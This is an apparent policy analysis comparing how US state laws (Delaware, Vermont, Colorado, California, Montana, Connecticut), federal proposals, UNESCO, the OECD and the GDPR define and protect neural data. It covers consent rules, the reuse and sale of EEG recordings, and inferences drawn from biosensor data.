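HB 380 adds neural data to the categories of sensitive data in Delaware's privacy act. Neither the state's announcement, Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), nor the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* defines the term. The law firm Baker Donelson's *The Delaware Effect* (2026) describes it as "brain activity measurements". That wording would exclude data from a muscle-sensing wristband, but it is the firm's paraphrase and therefore weak evidence of whether the law covers data from peripheral nerves.

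The more unusual part of HB 380 covers inferences. WilmerHale's *Delaware Adds New Requirements for Sensitive Data, Third-Party Contracts* (2026) quotes the new text, which applies to "inferences made based on personal data, alone or in combination with other data" when someone uses them to reveal or identify certain categories of sensitive data. The personal data need not come from a brain or body. Baker Donelson describes the clause more broadly than WilmerHale, as covering inferences that reveal sensitive data in general.

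Even on the wider reading, the clause is poorly suited to protecting mental privacy. Suppose an app estimates from a customer's pulse that she is anxious. The estimate reveals something about her mind but not her neural data, because no recording of her nervous system exists. It would more plausibly count as an inference about her mental health, since Delaware also lists mental health conditions, diagnoses, treatment and status as sensitive. An estimate that she is bored by an advertisement would be much harder to fit into that category.

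### Vermont's two laws

Vermont passed two laws on the subject within about a month. The first, Act 101, took effect when the governor signed it on 18 May 2026. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises six individual rights, including "mental and neural data privacy", freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised access to or manipulation of brain activity. Another right protects people from unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality", which resembles the right to psychological continuity that Ienca and Andorno proposed in 2017.

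The act defines neither neural data nor neurotechnology, and it attaches no penalties or compliance duties to the rights. The original bill defined terms such as "brain-computer interface" and "conscious bypass", required companies to delete neural data when a person withdrew consent, and let individuals sue. Legislators removed those provisions and instead told the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to recommend protections and "proposed definitions for relevant terminology" by 15 January 2027. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) calls the result a study bill.

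The second law, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (Act 145, 2026), does define neural data, using the same wording as Connecticut. But that definition applies only to the new privacy subchapter, so "neural data" remains undefined in Act 101's list of rights. The council could still propose a wider definition for that list, such as one that includes peripheral nerves.

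### Four kinds of data under six laws

Suppose one company sells an EEG headband, a wristband that records EMG, and a camera-based eye tracker that measures the wearer's gaze and pupil size. The headband's app also turns each EEG recording into a mood score from 0 to 100. The table shows whether each output would count as protected neural data, assuming that the law otherwise applies to the company, which means setting aside Montana's narrow definition of entities. "Uncertain" marks cells where the known wording supports more than one answer.

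| Law | EEG recording | EMG from the wristband | Gaze and pupil size | Mood score from EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Uncertain: it measures the brain, but the company may have to use it for identification | Uncertain: it may measure peripheral nerves, but the same condition may apply | Probably not: it measures the eye, though it could be biological data if used to identify the wearer | Uncertain: it comes from a brain measurement, but the company does not use it to identify anyone |
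| California | Yes: it measures the brain directly | Uncertain: EMG may measure peripheral nerves, or only allow inferences about them | Probably not: nerve activity would be an inference from the eye | Probably: the law excludes only inferences from non-neural information |
| Montana | Yes: it measures the brain directly | Uncertain: it may measure peripheral nerves, but the law excludes motor activity | No: the law excludes pupil dilation by name, and eye movement is motor activity | Probably: it is "data associated with neural activity" |
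| Connecticut | Yes: it measures the brain directly | Probably not: it records muscle and at most peripheral nerves | Probably not: it does not measure the brain or spinal cord | Probably: "any information" generated by a brain measurement is broad |
| Delaware | Almost certainly: EEG is the standard example of neural data | Uncertain: peripheral nerves may or may not count | Probably not, though a health inference from it could be sensitive | Uncertain: it could be neural data, a sensitive inference or neither |
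| Vermont (Act 145) | Yes: it measures the brain directly | Probably not, for the same reason as in Connecticut | Probably not, for the same reason as in Connecticut | Uncertain: the law mentions derived information for other data but not for neural data |

Even the states that cover peripheral nerves may not cover the wristband's data. In California, a regulator could argue that EMG measures the peripheral nervous system. The company could reply that its sensor records muscle activity, and that anything it learns about the nerves is inferred from non-neural information. The company has a better argument in Montana, where the law lists motor activity as non-neural, although a regulator could distinguish the electrical signal from the movement that follows it.

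The mood score also raises the question of how far a company can process a recording before the result stops being neural data. California's list of sensitive information covers personal information that "reveals" neural data, and a score of 62 reveals very little about the recording behind it. A court could still treat the score itself as information that the measurement generated. Vermont's list of sensitive data includes genetic and biometric data "or information derived therefrom", but its entry for neural data lacks that phrase. A company could argue that legislators left it out deliberately. But the definition of neural data covers "any information" from a measurement of the central nervous system, and the act's general definition of personal data includes derived data.

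Data outside the neural category can still be sensitive for other reasons. Vermont protects "consumer health data", which is personal data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health condition, diagnosis or status. A mood score that flags possible depression could qualify, whether it came from EEG or a pulse sensor. The eye tracker might produce biometric data if the company used it to recognise the wearer. The *Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, as it stood before HB 380, treated data from a video recording as biometric only if the company generated them to identify a specific person, so data from a camera that only follows someone's attention would not qualify.

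### The dispute over inferences from non-neural data

The Neurorights Foundation wants legislators to keep inferences from non-neural signals out of neural data laws. It recommends a definition adopted in June 2025 by the House of Delegates, the policy-making body of the American Medical Association. That definition covers data from the central and peripheral nervous systems, requires the use of a neurotechnology and excludes "data inferred from nonneural information". The delegates also opposed adding inferences from biosensors, which they called a distinct category of data with its own regulatory needs.

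The Foundation's case is partly political. The Foundation reports that legislators in the first four states considered and rejected the wider approach, with opposition from both parties. It also says that each kind of biosensor data has its own corporate interests ready to fight regulation. But the narrower bills passed easily. California's had no votes against it in either chamber, and in Connecticut, where opposition was greatest, only 17 legislators voted no. A separate law for neural data may well be the most that supporters can get through a legislature in one session.

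The Foundation also argues that non-neural biosensor data are much less sensitive. *Mental privacy*, by Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, gives reasons to treat brain recordings as special. It says that implants can translate neural signals into speech or intended movements, and that consumer scalp devices can infer things such as inner language, emotion and sexual orientation. The evidence on implants is strong, but the claim about inner language is more doubtful for consumer devices, since researchers still dispute whether anyone has decoded open-vocabulary text from EEG. The sensitivity argument is therefore weaker for the consumer devices that these privacy laws mainly address, although future decoders might extract more from stored recordings.

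In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026) argues that protecting neural data is necessary but "far from sufficient", because AI can infer mental activity from so much other data. He says the mind and body are not separate, and that bodily data also support inferences about what someone is thinking or feeling. He thinks the laws have the wrong focus and would change how the law regulates personal data generally. He also criticises many of the definitions for leaving out the peripheral nervous system. Connecticut's and Vermont's definitions do leave it out. Those in Colorado, California and Montana include it, but still don't cover most inferences from non-neural data.

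Victory similarly argues that a company's inference about someone's emotional state from their heart rate, breathing, perspiration and speech is functionally no different from one based on a nerve recording, and may reveal more. Victory worries that special laws for neural data encourage "neuroessentialism", the belief that such data are unique, and exaggerate what the technology can do. The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise wants regulators to protect people from harmful inferences about their mental and health states "regardless of the data source".

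However, a definition wide enough to satisfy these critics could cover almost everything. Typing requires signals from the brain to the hands, and Victory concedes that treating all typing data as sensitive neural data could be unworkable. That is a good reason to keep the term "neural data" fairly narrow, but a weaker reason to leave the inferences unregulated, since a legislature can protect them under another heading. Delaware's clause partly does this, and HB 380 passed with overwhelming support, according to the state's announcement. The Foundation wrote its note before that vote and may have been too pessimistic about what legislators will accept.

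The exclusion barely weakens protection for an EEG recording that a company wants to reuse, because the recording measures the brain directly. It matters much more to a lorry driver whose employer wants to monitor drowsiness. The employer could replace an EEG headband with a camera that tracks the driver's eyelids, get much the same warning and avoid most of these definitions.

These laws do not seem to have been aimed at trained decoders either. Sean Pauzauskie, the Neurorights Foundation's medical director, told KFF Health News that the spirit of the Colorado, California and Montana laws is to protect the neural data themselves, not to regulate an algorithm or AI that might use them.

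## What US laws require of companies that hold neural data

A company that holds neural data needs to check whether the state's law covers its kind of business and what the law requires before it uses, reuses or sells the data. California lets a company use neural data until the customer objects. Colorado, Connecticut and Montana require consent first, as will Delaware from January 2027 and Vermont from 2028. This is the main difference between the laws, but for old recordings, each state's rule on using data for new purposes matters more.

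### Which companies the laws cover

California's privacy act applies only to businesses that meet at least one of three tests: they have annual revenue above about $26.6 million; they buy, sell or share the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households; or they earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. Many headset start-ups would meet none of these tests.

Whether Delaware's and Vermont's laws apply to a company depends mostly on how many people's data it handles. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Delaware's act will apply from January 2027 to organisations that handle the personal data of 10,000 residents in a year, or 5,000 if more than a fifth of their revenue comes from selling personal data. Vermont's general threshold is 35,000 consumers, but it drops to 3,000 for sensitive data. Cooley points out that the law could therefore apply to a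 start-up with no revenue.

These thresholds are less strict than they look because both states are small. Delaware has about a million residents, so the law covers a company only if it has data on roughly one in a hundred of them. Account holders who never record anything also count, but a maker of specialist headsets could still fall below the threshold.

Mathews (2025), in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*, reports that Colorado's and Connecticut's laws apply to organisations of any size that process neural data. This is less clear for Colorado, whose general privacy act has size thresholds. Mathews also notes that California protects employees' neural data, while Colorado and Connecticut exempt workforce data. A Colorado employer that gives its staff EEG headbands may therefore have no duties to them under the state's privacy act.

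Lawyers disagree about who must follow Montana's law. Mathews writes that it applies to anyone who handles residents' neural data. But the amended code, in the Montana Legislature's *30-23-102. Definitions* (2025), keeps the old genetic-testing definition of "entity", and Perkins Coie describes the law's reach in the same terms. The narrower reading clearly fits the text better. If it is right, the most detailed consent rules in the country apply to a DNA-testing company that also sells headbands that record neural data, but not to a company that sells only the headbands.

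All six laws also exempt at least some medical data that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already covers.

### What companies must tell customers

California requires a notice at the point of collection that states the kinds of neural data collected, the purposes, how long the company will keep the data, and whether it will sell the data or share it for advertising. Colorado requires a notice that lists each purpose and every category of outside recipient. Connecticut also requires companies to state whether they use personal data to train large language models. Montana requires two documents, which Cooley's *Montana on the Brain* (2025) describes as a short overview and a fuller public notice that also covers security, retention and deletion.

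Few customers will read these notices, which matter mainly because several states later judge a new use of the data against the purposes the company stated in them.

Most of these states also require companies to write risk assessments. In Vermont, a company that processes neural data will have to weigh the benefits against the risks to consumers, and the attorney general can demand to see the assessment. Delaware limits this duty to organisations with data on at least 50,000 consumers, about one in twenty residents, a threshold that probably excludes most headset makers.

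### Consent first, or a right to limit

| Law | Before using neural data | Before selling them | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Notice; customers can limit some uses | Notice; customers can opt out | Attorney general and privacy agency; customers can sue over data breaches |
| Colorado | Consent | Consent to processing; customers can also opt out of sales | Attorney general |
| Connecticut | Consent | Consent | Attorney general |
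| Montana | Express consent | Separate express consent | Attorney general |
| Delaware (from January 2027) | Consent, and the use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate | Consent, and the sale must be strictly necessary for a product the customer requested | Attorney general |
| Vermont (from January 2028) | Consent, and the use must be reasonably necessary | Consent | Attorney general |

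Californians who exercise their right to limit the use of their neural data can restrict a company to what it reasonably needs to provide the goods or services they requested (Issar, Shugrue and Houghtlin, *State of Mind*, 2026). That would stop most secondary use, but the company may continue such use until the customer learns of the right and exercises it. Mathews adds that a company must offer the right only if it both uses the data beyond certain permitted purposes and uses it to infer characteristics about the consumer.

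In the other states, the company must ask for consent, and silence counts as refusal. Vermont's strict definition of consent, for example, requires a "clear affirmative act" and excludes acceptance of broad terms of use and agreement obtained through dark patterns (designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make). Emotiv's defence in Chile, that Girardi had accepted its terms when he set up his headset, would probably fail under that definition.

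Montana has the most granular consent rules. Mathews lists separate express consents for collection, use, disclosure, transfer to third parties, secondary uses, research, marketing and sale. This lets customers agree to some of these and refuse others, but it also gives them a long series of boxes to tick before they can use a device such as a headband, and people faced with many boxes tend to tick them all.

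As Issar and colleagues point out, better decoders also make it hard for even a careful customer to know what they are consenting to. Mathews says Colorado requires companies to refresh consent every 24 months. This partly addresses the problem, because customers can take newer decoders into account each time they are asked.

### Using old data for new purposes

Delaware and Vermont require more than consent. Delaware's HB 380 allows a company to process sensitive data only if the consumer consents and the processing is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes the company has disclosed. In practice, the company must need the data for the stated purpose, and must not use more of the data, or use them more intrusively, than that purpose justifies. A sleep app that needs one number per night would have trouble justifying keeping raw EEG permanently, even if every customer consented.

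The necessity test has a weakness because the company writes the purposes itself. Training an advertising model is plainly unnecessary if the company's notice mentions only sleep scores, but it starts to look necessary if the notice also mentions "advertising research". Cooley raises this problem for Vermont, where the test refers to the purposes "for which the sensitive data are collected", and advises companies to see a lawyer before they try broadening their notices this way.

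The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* calls Vermont's rule procedural because it ties the company to what it disclosed. A substantive rule would limit the company more directly, for instance to what the customer's product needs. Delaware's test for processing looks procedural too. WilmerHale is more optimistic, arguing that companies can no longer use their privacy policies "to reserve broad rights" over consumer data. That may prove true if the attorney general challenges vague purposes. HB 380 forbids generic descriptions of purpose in a company's contracts with its processors, the firms that handle data on its behalf, but no account of the law describes an equally explicit ban for the notice that customers see.

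Companies can also avoid the test by relying on an exception. The Future of Privacy Forum lists internal use of data for product improvement among Vermont's exceptions, which it describes as consistent with those in other states' privacy laws. Cooley thinks there is a credible argument that, even without an exception, a focus-training company may use customers' recordings to improve the same focus-training product. Most customers would probably accept that, but it is hard to say when an improved product has become a different one.

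### Selling recordings

Delaware's rule on sales is stricter than its rule on use. WilmerHale sets out five conditions for selling sensitive data:

- The disclosure must be "strictly necessary" to provide or maintain a product or service that the consumer affirmatively requested.
- The company must give clear notice beforehand of the data, the purpose and the identity of each buyer.
- The consumer must consent.
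- The company must keep a record of that consent for five years.
- It must hand over the record with any data protection assessment that the attorney general requests.

The first condition restricts companies the most because it depends on what the customer's product needs to function, not on the company's stated purposes. A headband that scores sleep works even if the company never sells the recordings to a data broker, so selling them is unlawful even if the customer agrees.

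NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, asked the governor to veto the bill, partly because it thought the "strictly necessary" standard was in tension with the consent requirement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Delaware Privacy Letter HB380* called the standard technically complex and burdensome. NetChoice's argument is not very persuasive, since a sale can be both necessary and agreed to. But NetChoice does identify a real drawback, because someone who would happily sell their recordings for research cannot do so through the company that holds them unless the company sets up a service for that purpose and the customer requests it. The privacy group EPIC, writing with Consumer Reports, supported the limit on sales.

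HB 380 also requires a company that has a lawful reason to disclose data to check the recipient's policies through questionnaires and a document review. Its contract must limit the recipient to specified purposes and give the company a right to stop unauthorised use. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the checks as novel among state privacy laws. These duties could help against function creep, because the original company would have some responsibility for what the recipient does. They do not help when a company licenses a model built from its recordings but keeps the recordings themselves.

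Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar restriction in California on 27 September 2026. The bill, AB 1542, would have restricted both the sale and the sharing of sensitive information, according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. Newsom wrote that he supported protecting sensitive data, but that "a categorical ban on sharing that information is a step too far". California already classed neural data as sensitive, so the ban would presumably have covered them. Californians can still opt out of sales, but a company may sell the recordings of anyone who has not.

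Vermont and Connecticut allow companies to sell neural data if the person it came from consents. Vermont's definition of a sale excludes transfers to affiliates and transfers in a merger or acquisition, so a larger company that wants an archive of brain recordings could buy the company that owns it. The buyer would still have to follow the limits on using the data for new purposes.

The Montana Legislature's *30-23-105. Disclosure* (2025) bars an entity from disclosing neural data to the consumer's employer, or to any company offering health, life or long-term care insurance, without express consent. The state also requires consent before an entity stores the data outside the United States, and Mathews says it prohibits any storage in countries under US sanctions or designated as foreign adversaries.

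### Deletion

Mathews reports that all four of the earlier laws let consumers see, correct and delete their neural data. Vermont and Delaware also include a right to deletion. But copies are difficult to find, and deleting recordings from a headset company's cloud does not delete copies the company has already sent to someone else.

Delaware's amendments let consumers ask for a list of the third parties that received their data, instead of just the categories that the old law provided. But this right no longer covers pseudonymous data. Companies often store research recordings under a code number, so the exception could exclude the recordings that a customer would most want to trace. A company can also leave a recipient off the list if naming it would reveal a trade secret.

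A 2026 Illinois bill, HB 5179, would set a stronger rule. According to Cooley (2026), a company would have 30 days after a person withdrew consent to delete the data and instruct every recipient to do the same. The recipients would then have to comply promptly.

### A worked case: from sleep scores to drowsy drivers

Suppose a company has sold an EEG sleep headband since 2025 and stored its customers' recordings. The customers are all adults who agreed only to sleep scoring. The company now wants to use the recordings to build a drowsiness alert for drivers, and it is large enough for California's and Delaware's laws to apply.

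**California.** The company needs consent if people who bought a sleep headband would not reasonably expect this use of their recordings. This test comes from California's general rule on data minimisation, which the Future of Privacy Forum classes as substantive. If customers would expect the use, an updated notice may be enough, but a product for motorists is different enough from a sleep score that asking for consent is safer. The company must also leave out the recordings of anyone whose request to limit use covers the project. The right to limit would not apply if training a detector does not count as inferring anything about the customers, but the rule on expectations still would.

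In Montana, a company that has never handled genetic data may have no duties under the state's law. If it also sells a DNA test, or if the attorney general adopts the wider reading of the law, it needs new, separate express consent. Morrison Foerster (2025) describes this as consent to use data beyond the primary purpose of the entity's "genetic testing product or service" and its "inherent contextual uses". That phrase makes little sense for a headband, which has no genetic testing purpose. If the phrase is read according to its evident aim, the company must ask before it uses sleep data for a driving product.

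**Delaware.** From 1 January 2027, the original consent will not cover the project, because a driver alert does not need to score sleep. The company should disclose the new purpose, ask each customer for consent again and use only the recordings that the alert requires. It is unsettled whether a new disclosure can fully fix the problem for recordings made under an old one. Delaware's act follows much the same model as Vermont's, so the company might instead rely on an exception for internal product improvement. That exception seems unlikely to cover a new product aimed at different customers, though a company with a large archive has good reason to try it.

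The results differ even more if a carmaker offers to buy copies of the recordings. In California, the company would have to give notice and honour opt-outs, and the rule on expectations would still apply. In Montana, if the law covers the company, it would need consent that names the carmaker. In Delaware, it almost certainly could not sell the copies, even with customers' consent, because the sale is not needed to provide the sleep service they requested.

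### Enforcement and company practice

Customers usually cannot sue a company that breaks these rules. State attorneys general enforce the laws, along with the state privacy agency in California, where individuals can sue only over data breaches. Until the end of June 2029, Vermont's attorney general will have to give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Vermont's legislature has said it will consider letting individuals sue if it does not give the attorney general enough money to enforce the law.

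The penalties could still be large. DataGuidance reports that Montana's genetic privacy act lets the attorney general recover actual damages and $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each customer as a separate violation, a company that misused the recordings of 1,000 Montanans would owe $2.5 million plus actual damages.

State enforcement of neural data laws is so far mostly theoretical. Mathews, Issar and colleagues, WilmerHale and the Future of Privacy Forum all describe the states' powers, but none reports a state using them in a case about neural data. There may have been such cases, since investigations often stay private. But Colorado's law, the oldest, has been in force only since August 2024, and a regulator would normally need a complaint or a leak to learn what a company does with recordings on its own servers.

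The best evidence on company practice is the Neurorights Foundation's 2024 review of 30 companies' privacy policies, done before most of these laws took effect. TrustArc's *Neurotechnology Privacy* reports the review's finding that 29 of the 30 companies reserved the right to transfer brain data to third parties, and that most policies were vague about whether this included selling the data. Fewer than 20% mentioned encryption. Five companies committed to telling customers about a breach, and three had adopted all the core safety measures the review looked for.

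TrustArc's headline for the first figure is "96.7% share brain data", which the study does not show. Cautious lawyers may reserve rights that a company never uses, and a company whose policy doesn't mention encryption may still encrypt everything. The Foundation also campaigns for neural data laws, so it had an interest in finding gaps. Even so, the policies are strong evidence of what customers had "agreed" to. A company could cite a broad clause of this kind as permission for almost any secondary use, a practice the newer consent rules are meant to end. Repeating the study in 2027, with four or five laws in force, would show whether companies have rewritten their policies or only added a tick box for consent.

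### The federal level

No federal statute deals specifically with neural data. Outside health care, the main protection is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Issar and colleagues, a company deceives customers if it misrepresents what it does with their recordings, and it may act unfairly if it fails to secure the recordings or uses them for secondary purposes without consent. A separate FTC rule requires some companies outside HIPAA to report breaches of health records, which could include neural data.

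Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to companies in every state, regardless of whether they handle genetic data or how many customers they have. It could therefore cover the headset maker that falls outside Montana's definition. But the FTC has to prove each case, usually after the harm has occurred. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, adds that the agency cannot directly regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration oversees. A company that never promised to use recordings for only one purpose is harder to accuse of deception, so a vague privacy policy also offers some protection against the FTC.

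In April 2025 Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey wrote to the FTC about these gaps. According to TrustArc, they urged the agency to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, clarify how existing protections apply to BCIs, and enforce the children's online privacy law for neural data. They also asked it to consider new rules limiting secondary uses such as AI training and behavioural profiling. Such rules would go further than most of the state laws because they would target particular uses directly rather than leave everything to the customer's consent.

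The same senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act, S. 2925, in September 2025. The bill would direct the FTC to spend a year studying neural data, identify where existing law falls short and recommend a framework that prevents misuse while allowing useful neurotechnology. It would not itself create consent rules or ban any use. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) reports that federal bills on neural data have been introduced but not enacted. Arnold & Porter (2025) considered it highly unlikely that Congress would legislate in the near future, and expected the states to develop inconsistent rules in the meantime. The MIND Act will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

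## UNESCO, OECD and European rules

UNESCO and the OECD have adopted the broadest standards for protecting neural data, but governments do not have to follow them. The European Union's data protection law binds companies but does not mention neural data, so how far it protects that data depends largely on how regulators and courts interpret it.

### Which rules are binding

UNESCO's General Conference adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes such recommendations as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. Although Smedley (2025), writing on the website of UNESCO's British national commission, says it "entered into force" on 12 November, it does not give anyone the right to sue a headset company for ignoring it.

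The Recommendation could still influence binding law. The law firm Covington suggests on its blog, Inside Privacy, that legislators could start from it and that lawyers could cite it when enforcing existing privacy laws. The firm believes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act, and cites this as a precedent. The timing weakens that precedent, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted that recommendation.

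The OECD's recommendations are not binding either, although the organisation expects its members to do their utmost to follow them. Its October 2026 paper on the governance of neural data is policy analysis and has no legal force.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and its AI Act of 2024 are binding in every member state. Both cover foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so a San Francisco headset seller with customers in Paris has to comply. For the most serious breaches of the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

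The Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states. Its data protection treaty, Convention 108, binds the countries that have ratified it. By June 2026, an updated version, Convention 108+, had 34 of the 38 ratifications it needs to take effect, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026). The organisation has been drafting guidelines that apply the treaty to neural data. Such guidelines help governments interpret the treaty but do not add to their obligations.

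### What UNESCO's Recommendation covers

UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions published a guide to the adopted Recommendation in January 2026. According to the guide, the Recommendation covers neural data, such as EEG recordings, which reveal information about the structure, activity and function of the nervous system. The Recommendation also covers "indirect neural data and non-neural data", such as eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance, if someone could infer a mental state from them.

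UNESCO's definition is much wider than those in US state laws. A camera that tracks a person's gaze and pupils is one of UNESCO's examples, but it probably falls outside all six state laws. The commissions explain that such data raise similar ethical and human rights issues to neural data, and Solove and Victory make a similar argument against the American definitions. The Neurorights Foundation had warned that legislators would not accept a definition this wide. UNESCO's member states did accept it, but this was easier because they were not imposing duties on their own companies. Guidance can also leave the limits of such a wide definition open, which a statute with penalties could not.

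### UNESCO on consent, work and marketing

The Recommendation asks governments to protect both types of data, for example by requiring "explicit opt-in or a legal basis" before anyone collects, processes, modifies or shares them. The guide mentions an exception for life-threatening medical emergencies.

The word "or" leaves governments a lot of freedom over secondary use. One country could require a headset company to ask its customers before it trains a new decoder on their recordings. Another could pass a law that permits the same training without consent, and still plausibly claim to follow the Recommendation. Inside Privacy also lists a principle of proportionality, under which the use of neurotechnology should be appropriate to the objectives pursued. That principle might count against the second country's law, but it is too general to settle whether the law complies.

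The rules for employers are stricter. The commissions accept that monitoring fatigue could make work safer for lorry drivers and machine operators. However, an employer should introduce neurotechnology only after consulting workers and their representatives and deciding jointly with them. Each worker should have to opt in and be free to opt out at any time. Governments should also prohibit employers from collecting the data outside working hours or using them for purposes workers have not agreed to.

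An employer would need both a worker's explicit approval and a legal basis to share the worker's data outside the business. A haulage firm, for example, could not pass its drivers' recordings to a headset maker for training without asking the drivers. This is a useful limit on reuse, but requiring approval protects workers less when the person asking can dismiss them. The commissions acknowledge that these systems can put implicit pressure on workers to comply. Requiring joint decisions may help, at least where workers have a union strong enough to refuse.

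Accounts of the marketing provisions differ in how strong they make them sound. The commissions write that governments should "address" the ethical questions raised by recommender systems, nudging, neuromarketing (the use of brain measurements to design or test advertising) and marketing during sleep. Inside Privacy is more specific:

- Governments should prohibit the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes.
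- They should restrict the use of neural data for nudging, which means steering people's choices without forbidding any option.
- They should prohibit the use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep.
- They should set specific rules for neuromarketing.

A ban on marketing during sleep would be relevant to sleep headbands, which record their wearers all night and some of which can also play sounds. The ban would apply whatever the wearer had agreed to. It would restrict what a company does to the wearer but would not stop the company from training a model on the recordings.

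The Recommendation also has separate provisions on children and a general commitment to the peaceful use of neurotechnology.

### How states report to UNESCO

The Recommendation is not binding, but UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit it to their competent authorities, usually the legislature or the responsible ministries, within a year of the end of the conference that adopted it. That deadline fell in November 2026. States must also report on what they have done about the Recommendation, at times the General Conference sets.

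A state can meet both duties without changing any law if it sends the text to a ministry and later reports that it did so. UNESCO has promised help, including a method for assessing a country's readiness and a framework for ethical impact assessments. Lawyers at Covington wrote that it "remains to be seen" how far governments will act. The United States, where Neuralink and Emotiv are based, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, after which it would have no duty to report.

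### The OECD's 2019 Recommendation

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) was the first international standard on the subject. It is narrower than UNESCO's because its stated purpose is responsible innovation "for health". It defines "personal brain data" as data about the functioning or structure of an identifiable person's brain that include unique information about their physiology, health or mental states. Neither an EMG recording from the wrist nor a pulse reading would fit that definition.

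The seventh of its nine principles asks governments, companies and researchers to explain how they collect, store and may use brain data gathered for health purposes, and to obtain adequate consent. It also asks them to promote opportunities for people to choose how others use and share their data, and to see, correct and delete it. Another provision opposes using brain data to discriminate against people, especially in commerce, legal proceedings, employment and insurance.

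Under the principle, organisations should protect the information from "unauthorised use", with data access agreements where appropriate. These contracts set out what a recipient may do with a data set. A hospital could use one to prohibit a company from passing on the hospital's EEG archive or using it for a different project. The Recommendation does not specify who can authorise a use. If a hospital's own committee can approve a new one, the patients may never hear about it.

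The ninth principle comes closer to dealing with function creep. It calls for mechanisms to anticipate and prevent harmful unintended uses before a technology is deployed, and gives intrusive surveillance and "unconsented assessment" as examples. This fits the case of the drowsiness detector whose data ends up in a dismissal hearing, since someone could have foreseen that use before the first sale. However, the principle does not make anyone responsible for anticipating such uses.

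The fourth principle, by contrast, encourages "open science", including shared infrastructure for pooling and archiving neurotechnology data. Researchers who want to train decoders on many people's recordings could cite it. Pooling data is compatible with protecting it if people agree to the pooling and contracts control access, but the Recommendation leaves each country to decide how to balance the two aims.

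Its review schedule is also slow. The OECD Council asked for a report on implementation within five years and at least every ten years after that. Brain foundation models could go through several generations between reports.

### The OECD's study of 16 companies

The October 2026 paper is more useful as evidence of how companies work. Two groups prepared it, one made up mainly of neurotechnology experts and the other of data protection officials and privacy and digital specialists. LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, reports that it includes a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six OECD countries. The companies generally sort their data into four types:

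- **Physiological data**, which come from the body.
- **Non-physiological data**, which do not.
- **Inferred data**, such as an AI model's conclusion about someone's emotions from their brain activity.
- **Ancillary data**, such as metadata from a medical device.

This classification puts a mood score in a different category from the EEG recording it was derived from, as do some readings of the US state laws. A company that organises its databases this way could easily apply strict rules to the recordings and weaker ones to the scores.

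The companies reported contact with medical device regulators, but almost none reported any with data protection authorities. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, called this mismatch the most interesting finding. It does not show that the companies were breaking the law, because developers need clearance before they can sell a medical device, while data protection law rarely requires approval in advance. Under the GDPR, for instance, a company has to consult the regulator beforehand only if its own risk assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. The sample was also small, at sixteen companies, and those that agree to talk to the OECD may be unusually careful. Still, the finding suggests that the authorities best placed to question secondary use often don't know about a product until someone complains.

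Most of the companies said they were unsure how the law classifies neural data and how the rules on medical devices, AI and privacy fit together. At a webinar, OECD policy analyst Christina Michelakaki described the main themes of the paper's five policy recommendations. Governments should clarify how the law classifies neural data, and which organisation is the controller, the one that decides why and how to use data, and which is only a processor. They should also strengthen data infrastructure through common standards and secure data sharing, and cooperate more closely with one another.

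Contracts that clearly state who is the controller and who is the processor would make it harder to hide the reuse of recordings. Suppose a headset maker stores its recordings with a cloud company that also trains AI models. If the cloud company is only a processor, it is not allowed to train its own models on the recordings. Once it decides to do so, it becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis.

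Michelakaki argued against a "one-size-fits-all approach" because companies collect, use and make money from neural data in different ways. Genser wants governments to treat neural data, and any inferences drawn from them, as sensitive from the start, and says the United Nations is converging on this approach. UNESCO's Recommendation goes further by covering inferences from signals other than brain recordings.

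### When the GDPR treats neural data as sensitive

The GDPR gives its strictest protection to sensitive data, which it calls "special categories" of data. These include genetic data, health data, data about sexual orientation, data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Neural data are not on the list, so a neural recording gets this protection only if it falls into one of the listed categories.

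A hospital's EEG is plainly health data, and a headband's record of someone's sleep probably is too. A concentration score is harder to classify, and its seller would probably prefer to call it a wellness or productivity feature.

Rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make that argument difficult. In 2022 the court held that data can be sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them. In 2023 it added that this applies even if the company does not want to learn that fact. An EEG can show signs of epilepsy, so a regulator could treat the raw recording as health data even if the app only displays a focus score. Neither case involved brain recordings, though. The first concerned officials' declarations of interests, and the second concerned Facebook's collection of data from other websites.

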